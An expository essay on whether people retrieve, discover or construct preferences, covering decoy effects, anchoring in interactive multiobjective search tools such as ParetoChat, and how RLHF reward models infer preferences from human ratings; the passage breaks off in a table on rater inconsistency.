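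Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, using 23 kinds of product, and got a reliable effect 11 times. This is more than the four or five expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, but significantly fewer than studies of this size should have found if the effect were general. Effects were much smaller when words or pictures distinguished the options.

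The decoy effect can persist when options are shown as pictures. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments in which the options were points on a scatterplot. Two gave good evidence of the effect, and the third was inconclusive. A scatterplot has no numbers beside each option, but people can easily see when one point beats another on both axes. This suggests that the ease of comparing options matters more than whether they are shown as numbers.

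*How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of actual purchases. The researchers analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 loyalty-card holders at a British supermarket chain, using prices from the till and quality ratings from Vivino, a wine review site. The records didn't list what was on the shelves, so the researchers assumed that customers could choose any wine that someone bought in the same shop on the same day. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines, each with a cheaper wine and a higher-rated one that sold about equally well. They then checked whether one of the pair was both cheaper and higher-rated than the average of the other wines available.

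When neither wine had this advantage, customers split evenly between the two. The cheaper wine's share rose by about 2 points when it had the advantage, and the better wine's rose by about 1 point when it did. The effect grew with the proportion of other wines that the target beat. These shifts are much smaller than the 22 points that Huber and colleagues found for a car, but Devine and colleagues estimate that a change of 1 to 2 per cent towards more expensive wines would have been worth about £19,000 in three months.

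The method could have missed some of the effect, because a wine so poor that nobody bought it would not appear in the records. It could also have exaggerated the effect, because the wines were not assigned to shops at random. Devine and colleagues controlled for the number, price and quality of the wines, but shops with many inferior wines may attract different customers. In a field experiment, Rafaï and colleagues (2022) found no decoy effect among the flights that a comparison site recommended.

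Customers who often bought wine showed little or no decoy effect, as the discovered reading predicts. But these customers may have picked up their usual bottle out of habit without looking at the others. They may also have disagreed with the Vivino ratings, in which case they would not have considered the supposed decoys inferior.

### Simonson's "medium" pillow

In 2008 Simonson, who had helped to establish both effects, argued that his field had made too much of them. He didn't dispute that people often construct preferences, but he wrote that much of the evidence came from a problem Hsee had studied. People struggle to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. Experimenters know this and can choose tasks and options that bring out an effect. They also usually measure a preference only once, when people choose, and don't check whether the effect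 lasts or survives use of the product.

Simonson proposed that people also have inherent preferences, stable dispositions that "reside within a person over an extended period, even before being tested". For example, he had been content with how he slept until he tried a particular pillow and was surprised by how much he liked it. He believed this preference had been dormant. He thought people could even be receptive to things that don't exist yet, as some were to the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive remote before anyone had made one. He expected inherent preferences to matter most when people experience a thing directly and have no obvious reference point. Six years later, Frederick and colleagues found that decoys failed with drinks people had tasted, which fits this prediction.

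This view also holds that people discover their preferences, but it doesn't require repeated practice, as Plott's does. Simonson thought one night on a pillow could be enough to discover a preference.

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift agreed in *The Synthesis of Preference* that researchers had gone too far in treating preferences as constructed, but they traced preferences to more general dispositions. In their view, someone who liked the Wii had no earlier preference about remotes, only a liking for lifelike games. A child who has never eaten chocolate may be disposed to like sweet things and so prefer chocolate to broccoli on first tasting both. A computer buyer may always have wanted speed but work out only in the shop how much a faster processor matters compared with more cores.

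Kivetz and colleagues also argued that context effects depend on preferences that already exist. A tenant who didn't care about rent or commuting time would have no reason to think the 25-minute flat worse than the 20-minute one, so it couldn't work as a decoy. People can see an option as a compromise only if they already prefer one direction on each attribute. The effects therefore can't show that people construct preferences from nothing. But a tenant can want lower rent and a shorter commute without knowing how much extra rent to pay for each minute saved, and decoys seem to change this rate.

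To combine the two kinds of preference, they adopted a formula that Tversky and Simonson had published in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here v(x) is the value of option x on its own, g(x, S) is the effect of the choice set, and θ is the weight of that effect. Kivetz and colleagues suggest that θ varies with the person, the product and the situation. It could be near zero for a frequent wine buyer and large for someone reading about unfamiliar televisions. But the formula assumes something their argument does not establish, which is that the tenant already has some rate for trading rent against time. Without that rate, the tenant could not give each flat a single number v(x). The decoy effect requires only that the tenant prefer less of both.

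Inherent preferences are also hard to test. A preference may look stable only because the person keeps meeting the same choice in the same context. Kivetz and colleagues concede that researchers can't easily tell whether Simonson liked the pillow because of a dormant preference or because of something in the shop that he didn't notice. They think a young theory deserves some leniency about testing, but without a test one could credit people with a dormant preference for any product that later succeeds. A better test would measure people's dispositions first, use them to predict who will like a new product, and then let people try it. Kivetz and colleagues recommend looking for ways to reveal dispositions before people have experienced the product.

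Another reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), rejects the contrast between stable and constructed preferences, since people can construct a preference that lasts. It also argues that context can affect both how much people expect to enjoy something and how much they actually enjoy it. If so, context could have affected Simonson's night on the pillow too, and experience doesn't directly reveal an inherent preference.

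Kivetz and colleagues still believed that construction played a major part in real decisions, and cited a 2004 study by Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan. Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce five decoy effects, including one that those three reported in 2004. The later evidence on decoys has therefore favoured Simonson's claim that experiments overstated construction. It is weaker evidence on whether inherent preferences exist, because people who ignore a decoy may be influenced by something else.

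### The choice set as information

The psychologists Craig McKenzie, Shlomi Sher and colleagues argue that people may have good reasons to respond to the choice set, because the options on offer are a sample of what is available. A newcomer who finds the 20-minute flat more appealing after seeing one at 1,800 may have learned what housing costs in the city. This account also fits Hsee's results with dictionaries and CD changers.

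Partial preferences can also explain the compromise effect. Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer proposed in 1997 that people infer what they want from what is on sale. A tenant may not know how much extra rent they would pay to save a minute of commuting, but know that they dislike commuting about as much as most people do. If landlords offer the range of flats that tenants want, the middle flat is a sensible guess. The tenant has a settled preference relative to other people's, but needs to see the available flats to turn it into an amount of rent per minute. The inference goes wrong if a seller adds an expensive option only to make another one look moderate.

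For decoys, the closest evidence concerns popularity. Huber and colleagues suggested that people may assume every option on a list sells well, so a second cheap beer would make cheap beer look popular. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) tested this with beer, cars and television sets in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, and their results supported it. The decoy's perceived popularity helped explain the size of the effect, as did people's knowledge of the product and several other factors. The weak effect among frequent wine buyers also fits, because people who know the market learn little from an added option.

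Other results don't fit this account. If people were learning about the range of quality on the market, adding a beer rated 30 should have raised the target's share more than adding one rated 40, but it didn't. The bets are the hardest to explain this way, because someone offered a 28 per cent chance of $516 already knows everything relevant about that bet, and learns nothing about the value of money or the size of the chance from seeing a worse one. Yet adding a worse bet still doubled the target's share when people read the probabilities as numbers. It had no effect when the probabilities were shown on wheels, which gave almost the same information, since people could estimate the probabilities from them to within about 2 points. In this case the decoy seems to have changed how people weighed chance against money, which wouldn't happen if they had a settled rate for trading one against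 the other.

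## Interactive search along a Pareto front: whether the starting point decides the result

A decoy adds one option to a list that people can read in full. In engineering and logistics, the list may contain thousands of options, and people see only the few that a program shows them. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) used test problems with three objectives whose Pareto fronts contained 4,928 solutions on average. Nobody can compare that many, so a program that helps people choose has to pick a starting point and lead them along the front. If people already have a settled trade-off preference, they should reach the same solution wherever they start, though the search may take longer from some starting points.

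People can shorten the search by fixing the weights beforehand. A tenant who states that a minute is worth 18 a month gets the 30-minute flat without the program having to find the others. But Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* that people who know little about a problem may state preferences that misdirect the search. The program could instead compute the whole front and let the person choose from it. People then don't have to name weights before they know what is possible, but Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) note in *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* that choosing from a large front can be laborious or even impractical.

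In an interactive method, the program shows the person one or a few solutions, the person reacts, and the program uses the reaction to search for the next ones. This suits people who need to see what is attainable before they know what they want, but they see the first solutions when their preferences may be least settled.

### One round of three methods

A solver needs a single number to maximise, so these methods combine the objectives into one formula. The simplest is the weighted sum:

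maximise w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x)

Here z₁(x) and z₂(x) are the scores of option x on two objectives, where higher is better, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. For the flats, z₁ is minus the rent and z₂ is minus the commute time in minutes. Setting w₁ to 1 and w₂ to w gives the tenant's value function from earlier.

The Zionts–Wallenius method (1976) assumes that the person has weights of this kind and narrows them down through pairwise comparisons. Suppose the program starts with w = 10, which makes the 45-minute flat at 1,000 the best of the five. It then offers the tenant the 30-minute flat at 1,200, which costs 200 more and saves 15 minutes. If the tenant prefers it, their w must be above 13.3, so the program discards all lower values. It then tries a weight from the remaining range, say 25, which leads to the 20-minute flat at 1,400. The comparisons continue until one flat is best under all the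 remaining weights.

Minimizing a weighted sum can't find every option on a front. Suppose the agent also has a flat 25 minutes away at 1,320. No other flat is both nearer and cheaper, so it belongs on the front. At w = 20, its rent and weighted commute add up to 1,820, compared with 1,800 for both the 20-minute and the 30-minute flats. At any other w, at least one of those two flats beats it by more than 20. A program that uses only weighted sums will never propose this flat, even to a tenant who would like it best.

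Reference-point methods avoid this problem by asking people for target levels instead of weights. They use an achievement function, which Andrzej Wierzbicki introduced in 1982:

maximise min[w₁(z₁(x) − r₁), w₂(z₂(x) − r₂)] + ρ[w₁(z₁(x) − r₁) + w₂(z₂(x) − r₂)]

The targets are r₁ and r₂. The weights can simply put the objectives on a common scale, and ρ is a very small number that breaks ties. The first part largely determines the choice by finding the option whose worst shortfall from the targets is smallest. Suppose the tenant asks for a 20-minute commute and a rent of 1,000. The table shows how far each of the original five flats misses each target, as a share of the full range of rents (900) or commutes (50 minutes). A negative figure means the flat is better than the target.

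| Flat | Rent shortfall | Commute shortfall | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 1,800 | 0.89 | −0.20 | 0.89 |
| 20 minutes, 1,400 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| 30 minutes, 1,200 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 45 minutes, 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60 minutes, 900 | −0.11 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The program proposes the 30-minute flat. The tenant can accept it or change the targets, for example to 15 minutes and 1,200, and the program would then propose the 20-minute flat. If the 25-minute flat were on the list, the program would propose it to a tenant who asked for 25 minutes and 1,300.

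NAUTILUS, a method from 2010, starts from a deliberately poor point. For the flats, this could be 60 minutes at 1,800, which combines the longest commute and the highest rent on the front. If the tenant wants both to improve at the same pace relative to their ranges, the best match is the 30-minute flat. If the program moves a quarter of the way there, it reaches 52.5 minutes at 1,650. No such flat exists, but the tenant can see that the 20-, 30- and 45-minute flats are better on both attributes, and can choose a new direction. Every step improves both attributes, so the tenant never has to give anything up. But the first step rules out the 10-minute and 60-minute flats, because each is now worse on one attribute. A direction chosen with little thought at the start can therefore limit the result.

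### Two starting points, two flats

Suppose a program shows the tenant one flat and offers the next one along the front. The tenant is sure that a minute is worth more than 8 and less than 30 but has no view about the values in between, and switches only when sure that the new flat is better.

If the search starts at the 10-minute flat, the tenant can save 400 by accepting ten more minutes, which is 40 per minute. That is clearly worthwhile, so the tenant moves to the 20-minute flat. The next move would save only 20 per extra minute. The tenant isn't sure that is worthwhile and stops.

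If the search starts at the 60-minute flat, moving to the 45-minute flat costs 6.7 for each minute saved, so the tenant moves. The next move would cost 13.3 a minute, so the tenant stops. The same tenant, choosing from the same five flats, ends up 20 minutes from work in one search and 45 minutes in the other. A tenant with a firm w of 18 would reach the 30-minute flat from either end.

However, even with a firm w, the starting point can still affect the result, because people often show loss aversion, giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a tenant values a minute at 18 but counts every loss one and a half times. Starting from the 10-minute flat, the tenant accepts the first ten extra minutes, because they feel like a loss of 270 and save 400. The next ten also feel like a loss of 270 but save only 200, so the tenant stays at 20 minutes. Starting from the 60-minute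 flat, the tenant pays 100, which feels like 150, to gain 15 minutes worth 270. The next 15 minutes are also worth 270, but their price of 200 feels like 300, so the tenant stays at 45 minutes.

The two tenants end at the same pair of flats for different reasons. One lacks an exact rate, and the other has one but applies it differently depending on what they would have to give up. An observer can't tell which tenant is which from the end points alone.

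### What happened when people searched

The idea that people anchor on the starting point in this kind of search dates to work by French in 1984, according to *Path Dependence in Operational Research* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016). The paper also cites Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), who attributed the influence of reference points to loss aversion.

Buchanan and Corner (1997) tested whether the starting point affects the result in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*. People solved a problem with three objectives using the Zionts–Wallenius method or a free search, in which they could explore the possible solutions as they liked. The starting point influenced the result with the Zionts–Wallenius method but had no significant effect in the free search.

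The experiment doesn't prove that free search removes anchoring, because a non-significant effect may still be real. The methods also differ in several ways. The Zionts–Wallenius method usually gives people a fixed starting solution, asks for pairwise judgements and uses the answers to rule out weights. If the starting solution influences an early answer, the program may never return to the solutions that answer excluded, whereas people searching freely can go back. Buchanan and Corner suggested that a method's structure determines how strongly people anchor, but a direct test would change one feature at a time.

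### The analyst's first suggestion

Even when people don't search a front, an analyst who helps them write down a value function has to start from some number. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) tested whether that number influences the result. Its 320 online participants, from six European countries, imagined renting one of several studio flats that differed only in rent (700 to 1,500 euros) and distance from work (5 to 20 kilometres).

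The procedure builds a curve by finding midpoints. The analyst suggests a rent, say 1,180 euros, and asks whether a drop from 1,500 to 1,180 is worth as much extra commuting as a drop from 1,180 to 700. If it isn't, the analyst tries other rents until the two drops are worth the same. That rent gets a value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for the worst rent (1,500) to 1 for the best (700). The analyst then finds the midpoint of each half in the same way, which gives the rents with values of 0.25 and 0.75.

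Sun and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group considered low rents, first 860 and then 1,020 euros, before naming a midpoint. Another considered high rents, first 1,340 and then 1,180 euros. The other three groups tested remedies. One received no suggestion, and the other two received a low and a high suggestion in opposite orders. The suggestions for distance followed the same pattern. The midpoints in the table are on a scale from 0 (the lowest rent or shortest distance) to 1 (the highest rent or longest distance).

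| Suggestions | Rent midpoint | Distance midpoint | Score of the test flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The difference between 0.42 and 0.49 is 56 euros on the full range of rents. The last suggestions that the low and high groups saw were 160 euros apart, so the midpoints moved about a third as far. The effect was medium for rent (0.59 standard deviations) and somewhat smaller for distance (0.42).

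The last column shows how the suggestions affected the overall score of a flat. Before the midpoint questions, participants had adjusted a test flat until they liked it as much as two others, each of which had the best value on one attribute and the worst on the other. Sun and colleagues had set the ranges so that both attributes had a weight of 0.5. The two comparison flats therefore scored 0.5 whatever the midpoints were, and the test flat should have scored 0.5 too. Participants' value functions put it above 0.5 for 51 per cent of the low group and 82 per cent of the high group.

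All three remedies brought the test flat's average score significantly below the high group's, and none worked significantly better than the others. Dropping the suggestion is the simplest remedy. Most of the distortion seems to have come from the high suggestions, since people who saw no suggestion gave almost the same midpoints as those who saw low ones. The results for distance are less certain, because the test across all five groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

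The remedies didn't remove every inconsistency. When participants compared whole flats, they judged the test flat equal to the other two, which implied a score of 0.5. But when the researchers rebuilt its score from the midpoints, it averaged 0.54, which was reliably higher. This difference violates procedure invariance, and it appeared even when participants had no suggestion to anchor on.

Sun and colleagues start from Slovic's view that people construct preferences, so they don't treat any of the curves as the true one. Their results don't establish that view, because someone with a settled curve might still rely on the analyst's number if the question is hard to follow. Confusion may well have contributed to the results, since the researchers excluded 84 of the 440 recruits, whose midpoints lay outside the permitted range or were all identical.

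### The order of the steps

Sometimes the starting solution stays the same and only the order of the questions changes. In the even swaps method, a person changes one attribute of an option and offsets this with a change in another, so that the option stays equally good. Once all the options are equal on an attribute, the person can ignore that attribute. They repeat this until one option is clearly best.

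Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found that different sequences of swaps systematically led people to different choices. They traced this to loss aversion and to the compatibility effect that also makes people overprice long shots. Small errors in individual swaps can add up over a sequence.

Suppose, for example, that the tenant choosing between the original pair of flats values a minute at 18 but gives 1.3 times the normal weight to whichever attribute is used as the unit of measurement.

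| Swap | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the 45-minute flat's commute to 20 minutes and raise its rent to compensate | 20 minutes at 1,346, against 20 minutes at 1,400 | The 45-minute flat |
| Cut the 20-minute flat's rent to 1,000 and lengthen its commute to compensate | 37 minutes at 1,000, against 45 minutes at 1,000 | The 20-minute flat |

In the first row, the 25 minutes should be worth 450 a month, but the extra weight on rent reduces this to 346. In the second row, a rent cut of 400 should be worth 22 extra minutes, but the tenant accepts only 17. Without the extra weight, the tenant would choose the 20-minute flat by either route.

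Such errors can also cancel out. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen describe a person for whom three attributes matter equally, but who doubles the weight of whichever one is used as the reference in a comparison. Comparing the first attribute with the second and the second with the third gives weights of 4, 2 and 1. If the person also compares the third with the first, using the third as the reference, the biases cancel and the best estimate is equal weights. Analysts can plan for this only if they know in which direction each question biases the answer.

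Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, used simulations to test several other remedies. One is to compare every option with an imaginary one near the middle, so that no real option sets the standard for gains and losses. Another is to use an attribute on which all the options are alike as the measuring stick. A third is to restart the process after eliminating some options. The standard procedure reached the same result as a bias-free one in 86 per cent of simulated cases. Combining the three remedies raised this to 98 per cent but took about twice as many swaps. The simulated people all had exact weights, so these figures measure how well the remedies protect an existing preference, not what they do for someone who has none.

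### Preferences that drift during the search

People may also change their minds as they learn what is possible, which researchers call preference drift. Shavarani and colleagues simulated such changes and tested ways for a program to detect them and discard outdated or conflicting answers. These methods improved the solutions the program found, but the researchers wrote the changes into the simulation themselves, so we can learn little from the results about how often real people drift or why.

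When a person's answers conflict, a program can't easily determine whether to use the earlier or the later one. Suppose the tenant turns down the 30-minute flat early on and then accepts it after seeing ten others. The tenant may have learned that short commutes cost more than expected, the first answer may have been a mistake, or the flats shown in between may have changed the tenant's idea of a normal rent. Discarding the earlier answer makes sense in the first two cases, but in the third the program would keep the answer that its own proposals had influenced.

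A conflict can also mean that the formula leaves something out. Shavarani and colleagues use the term "hidden objectives" for features that matter to the person but that the program isn't optimising. For example, a tenant may reject the 30-minute flat because the street is noisy, even though the rent and commute are right. A program that includes only rent and commute would wrongly record a change in how much the tenant values a minute of commuting.

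### Searching in ordinary language

ParetoChat, which Gökhan Ceyhan of the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway described in October 2026, lets people steer a search in ordinary language. One component classifies the user's message as a request, feedback or both. A language model then converts the request into weights, targets, an order of priority, limits on the objectives or other settings for a conventional optimisation program, which finds the solution. The language model explains the result and the settings behind it, and the user replies.

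In one conversation, a user was choosing among delivery plans that differed in cost and average delivery time. When the user asked for an equal balance, ParetoChat set both weights to 0.5, and the solver returned a plan that averaged 36 minutes and cost 9,000 euros. The user then asked for something around 30 minutes. ParetoChat used 30 minutes as a target and returned a plan that averaged 34 minutes and cost 25,000 euros. The user found this too expensive and asked for something in between. ParetoChat limited cost and time to the range between the two earlier plans and found one that averaged 35 minutes and cost 14,000 euros.

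The user's first message influenced more than the first result. Ceyhan explains that ParetoChat passed over a plan with a delivery time of exactly 30 minutes, at 100,000 euros, because the user had begun by asking for balance. The user then saved the 35-minute plan and asked for a summary, having seen only delivery times between 34 and 36 minutes, although the front ran from 30 to 49. The user never saw a plan that was two minutes slower than the first plan shown and cost a third less, at 6,000 euros.

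The meaning of "equal balance" also depended on plans that the user would probably never have chosen. The solver measured each cost and time as a share of its range before applying the weights, and two plans with 30-minute deliveries cost at least 100,000 euros. Without those two plans, the cost range would have been much narrower, and the same weights would have returned the 38-minute plan at 6,000 euros. The solver's choice therefore violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, whatever the user's preferences were.

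### ParetoChat against older methods

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with a reference-point method and with NIMBUS, in which the user looks at a solution and says which objectives should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. A language model played the user. It had a hidden value function that it couldn't see, but it could ask for the score of any solution it had received. In half of the tests, the function was a weighted sum. In the other half it was

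V(z) = −Σ wᵢ(best possible zᵢ − zᵢ)²

so that an improvement counted for more when an objective was far from its best possible value. Each method had 30 runs on each kind of problem, with at most 15 requests per run. The table shows how many runs found the best solution on the front.

| Problem | Value function | NIMBUS | Reference points | ParetoChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, two objectives | Weighted sum | 22 | 7 | 15 |
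| | Squared distance | 15 | 16 | 9 |
| Knapsack, three objectives | Weighted sum | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| | Squared distance | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Knapsack, four objectives | Weighted sum | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| | Squared distance | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Set partitioning, two objectives | Weighted sum | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| | Squared distance | 21 | 27 | 18 |

ParetoChat did about as well as NIMBUS overall when the hidden function was a weighted sum, and worse than both NIMBUS and the reference point method when it wasn't. But the user scored only five to seven solutions on average with ParetoChat, compared with between 9 and 25 with the other two. Most of ParetoChat's shortfalls were also small. On the three-objective problems with a weighted sum, its final solution fell short of the best by 4.2 per cent of the distance between the best and worst solutions on the front. The shortfall was 1.6 per cent for reference points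 and 6.4 per cent for NIMBUS.

ParetoChat did better on the three-objective problems when Ceyhan told the simulated user to make at least 15 attempts. It found the best solution in 9 runs instead of 1, and the average shortfall fell to 1.7 per cent. A real manager might stop sooner. Ceyhan cites a 1997 review by Korhonen and Wallenius, who reported that people often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied, tired or reluctant to accept further losses.

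The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro both played the user and interpreted the user's requests. It may have phrased the requests in ways that it could easily interpret, so people might get worse results. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of the starting point, because each method started differently. The reference-point method always began with the best possible value of every objective as its target, NIMBUS began from a point halfway between the best and worst values, and ParetoChat began with whatever the simulated user asked for first.

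### When the program misunderstands

Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past records from Just Eat Takeaway's dispatch system. One case had 449 orders and 284 couriers, and the aim was to keep three totals low: delivery delay, pickup delay and couriers' travel time to the restaurants. The user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and the other two objectives 0.1 each, and the solver returned a plan with a total delivery delay of 288 minutes. The user then asked how low the delay could go, and ParetoChat sent the same weights and got the same plan. When the user repeated the question, ParetoChat raised the weight on delivery delay to 0.9, and the delay fell to 285 minutes.

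A weighted sum lets the solver accept some extra delay if the other objectives improve enough, however high the weight on delay is. The user wanted a strict order of priority, with delivery delay first and the other objectives only breaking ties. ParetoChat set this up only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method" by name. The delay stayed at 285 minutes, so the mistake made little difference to the lowest delay found, but the user couldn't have known this beforehand. The new plan was also worse than the previous one, with more late pickups and no improvement on the other two objectives, because the company's solver doesn't guarantee the best solution.

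Requests for a plan "in between" two earlier ones could also go wrong. This solver didn't accept limits on the objectives, so ParetoChat chose weights between the ones that had produced the earlier plans. One such request produced a plan with a total pickup delay of 8 minutes, although the earlier plans had delays of 4 and 5 minutes.

ParetoChat shows its settings so that users can correct them, but here the user had to know a technical term to do so. These errors also make it harder to learn from what people do. If a manager's requests seem inconsistent, the manager may have changed their mind, or ParetoChat may have searched for something they didn't ask for.

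### Finding a preference or forming one

The simulated user had a fixed value function from the start, but didn't know it and learned about it by scoring solutions. The test therefore assumes that people's preferences already exist and are discovered during the search. ParetoChat's output couldn't change any solution's score, so the test can't distinguish a tool that helps people form preferences from one that only helps them find the preferences they already have.

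Suppose a real dispatch manager has no view on how many minutes of courier travel are worth one minute of delivery delay. ParetoChat presents its first plan as balanced, and the manager accepts the rate it implies as reasonable and makes only a few small adjustments. Another manager, who also has no view, begins by asking for the lowest delay, comes to regard that as normal, and settles on a plan with much less delay and much more travel. Both managers are satisfied, but we can't calculate how far either plan falls short of the best one, because neither manager started with a value function that could define which plan was best.

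Ceyhan similarly notes that real preferences may be incomplete, depend on context and develop during the search. He treats the hidden functions as a way to compare methods under controlled conditions. They can show that a method misses good solutions even when the user's preferences are perfectly stable, which is a serious fault under any of the four readings.

Only an experiment with people can show whether a tool changes what they want. Researchers could randomly assign each person a starting solution, let them search until satisfied, and then offer them the solutions reached from other starting points. If people retrieve their preferences, those with the same preferences should end in about the same place. If people discover their preferences, the starting point should matter less as they see more of the front. People with partial preferences should stop at different places within a range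 and be unsure when comparing them. If people construct their preferences, they should tend to favour solutions like the ones they saw first, even when offered the alternatives. The researchers would have to present the final solutions as equal candidates, since someone who thinks of one as their own may be reluctant to give it up. Asking again a few weeks later, without reminding people of the first session, would show whether any preference they formed had lasted.

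### Designing a better search

Even before such an experiment is run, designers can have a program start the search from more than one place, for example once from the cheapest solution and once from the fastest. If both searches end at the same solution, the person can trust it more. If they end at different ones, the person learns that the result may depend on the starting point, which a single search would have hidden. The results of Sun and colleagues suggest that a low and a high starting value can partly offset each other when one person sees both. Two searches take more effort, so on a small problem it may be enough to offer the result of the second search as an alternative to the first.

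Programs should also bring back solutions that the person rejected early. Korhonen and Wallenius reported that people reconsider discarded options and make mistakes, so treating an early answer as final is risky. Quadt and colleagues point out that a program that asks only about the current favourite can also settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than one farther away. ParetoChat keeps earlier solutions and lets the user refer back to them, but the user has to think to do so. A program could offer a few of them again without being asked, next to a different alternative. If the tenant now accepts the 30-minute flat, the program should treat the trade-off as open unless the tenant can say what changed.

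Before making its first proposal, the program can solve the problem once for each objective and show the results together, so that users see how far each objective can go. The delivery planner would have seen that times ran from 30 to 49 minutes and that the fastest plan cost 100,000 euros. The range can also influence people, as in Hsee's experiments, and seeing two extremes may make the middle look like a compromise. But people at least learn from the real range what they can have, while they may learn nothing from an analyst's first guess at a midpoint. A user who could never pay 100,000 euros should be able to say so before the program calculates what counts as balanced.

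When different starting points lead to different answers, the program should report a region of the front. For the tenant who stopped at 20 minutes in one search and 45 in the other, this region would include the 30-minute flat between them. The program could show that the 20-minute flat is best if a minute is worth more than 20 a month, the 45-minute flat if it is worth less than 13.3, and the 30-minute flat otherwise. The tenant can then consider what a minute is worth, or pick any of the three for another reason. Simulations by Quadt and colleagues offer some support for keeping a region open. Their program learns from pairwise comparisons which regions a person prefers, and it narrows the search more cautiously than the methods they compared it with. The remaining region more often contained the person's favourite solution, although the average solution in the final set was slightly worse.

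A region is less convenient for a system that has to act by itself. Ceyhan plans to infer managers' preferences from their ParetoChat sessions and pass them to the software that assigns couriers in real time. If a manager's final weights depended on which plan they happened to see first, that chance event would affect every later delivery. Running a few sessions from different starting points would show which weights stay the same, and the company could then decide the rest openly.

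## Human ratings used to train language models

Developers of language models infer what people want from a limited number of judgements and build it into software, as Ceyhan plans to do for delivery managers, but on a large scale. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that can already follow instructions writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the one they prefer or gives each a score. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. Raters judge only a small share of the answers that the language model writes during training, and the reward model scores the rest.

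Reward models trained on comparisons usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

R(a) and R(b) are the scores of two answers to the same request. With only two options and no context effects, this is the earlier formula for the probability of choosing each flat. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

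Developers who use the formula this way assume the retrieved reading with noise, in which each rater has a fixed score for each answer and sometimes misreports which is higher. They usually also fit one set of scores for all raters. If 73 of 100 raters choose answer a, its fitted lead is 1 whether every rater would choose a 73 per cent of the time, 73 raters would always choose it and 27 never would, or 46 would always choose it and 54 would choose either answer with equal probability. Only repeated judgements by the same people could distinguish these cases, and most training data contain very few.

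### Comparing two answers or scoring one

Scores and comparisons often disagree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. The order implied by the scores did not match the choice in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Many of these mismatches may not be reversals, because a pair counted as a mismatch if both answers got the same score but the rater preferred one of them, and people gave a large proportion of answers the top score. The answers in mismatched pairs also tended to be closer in quality. Even when people did the same task, one person's choice matched the majority of three others only 62.7 per cent of the time.

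Whether people scored or compared answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on a language model's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference answer, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the chosen answers one at a time, the improvements were 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on scores.

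Scores depend on how a person uses the scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) describes annotators who made aesthetic judgements on a five-point scale. One gave the lowest or highest score 10 per cent of the time, and another did so 81 per cent of the time. The annotators agreed with each other more when they compared pairs.

Comparisons, however, can make small differences count for too much. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges and rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared answers and in 9 per cent when they scored each one separately. People might react differently, but in Hsee's evaluability experiments they also gave more weight to hard-to-judge differences when they could compare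 two options. When the AI company Cohere evaluates its models, annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 and then say which they prefer (*Command A*, 2025), so the company can at least see when scores and preferences conflict.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for raters who contradicted themselves. In the first, PRISM, people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale during conversations. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar requests rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

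| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

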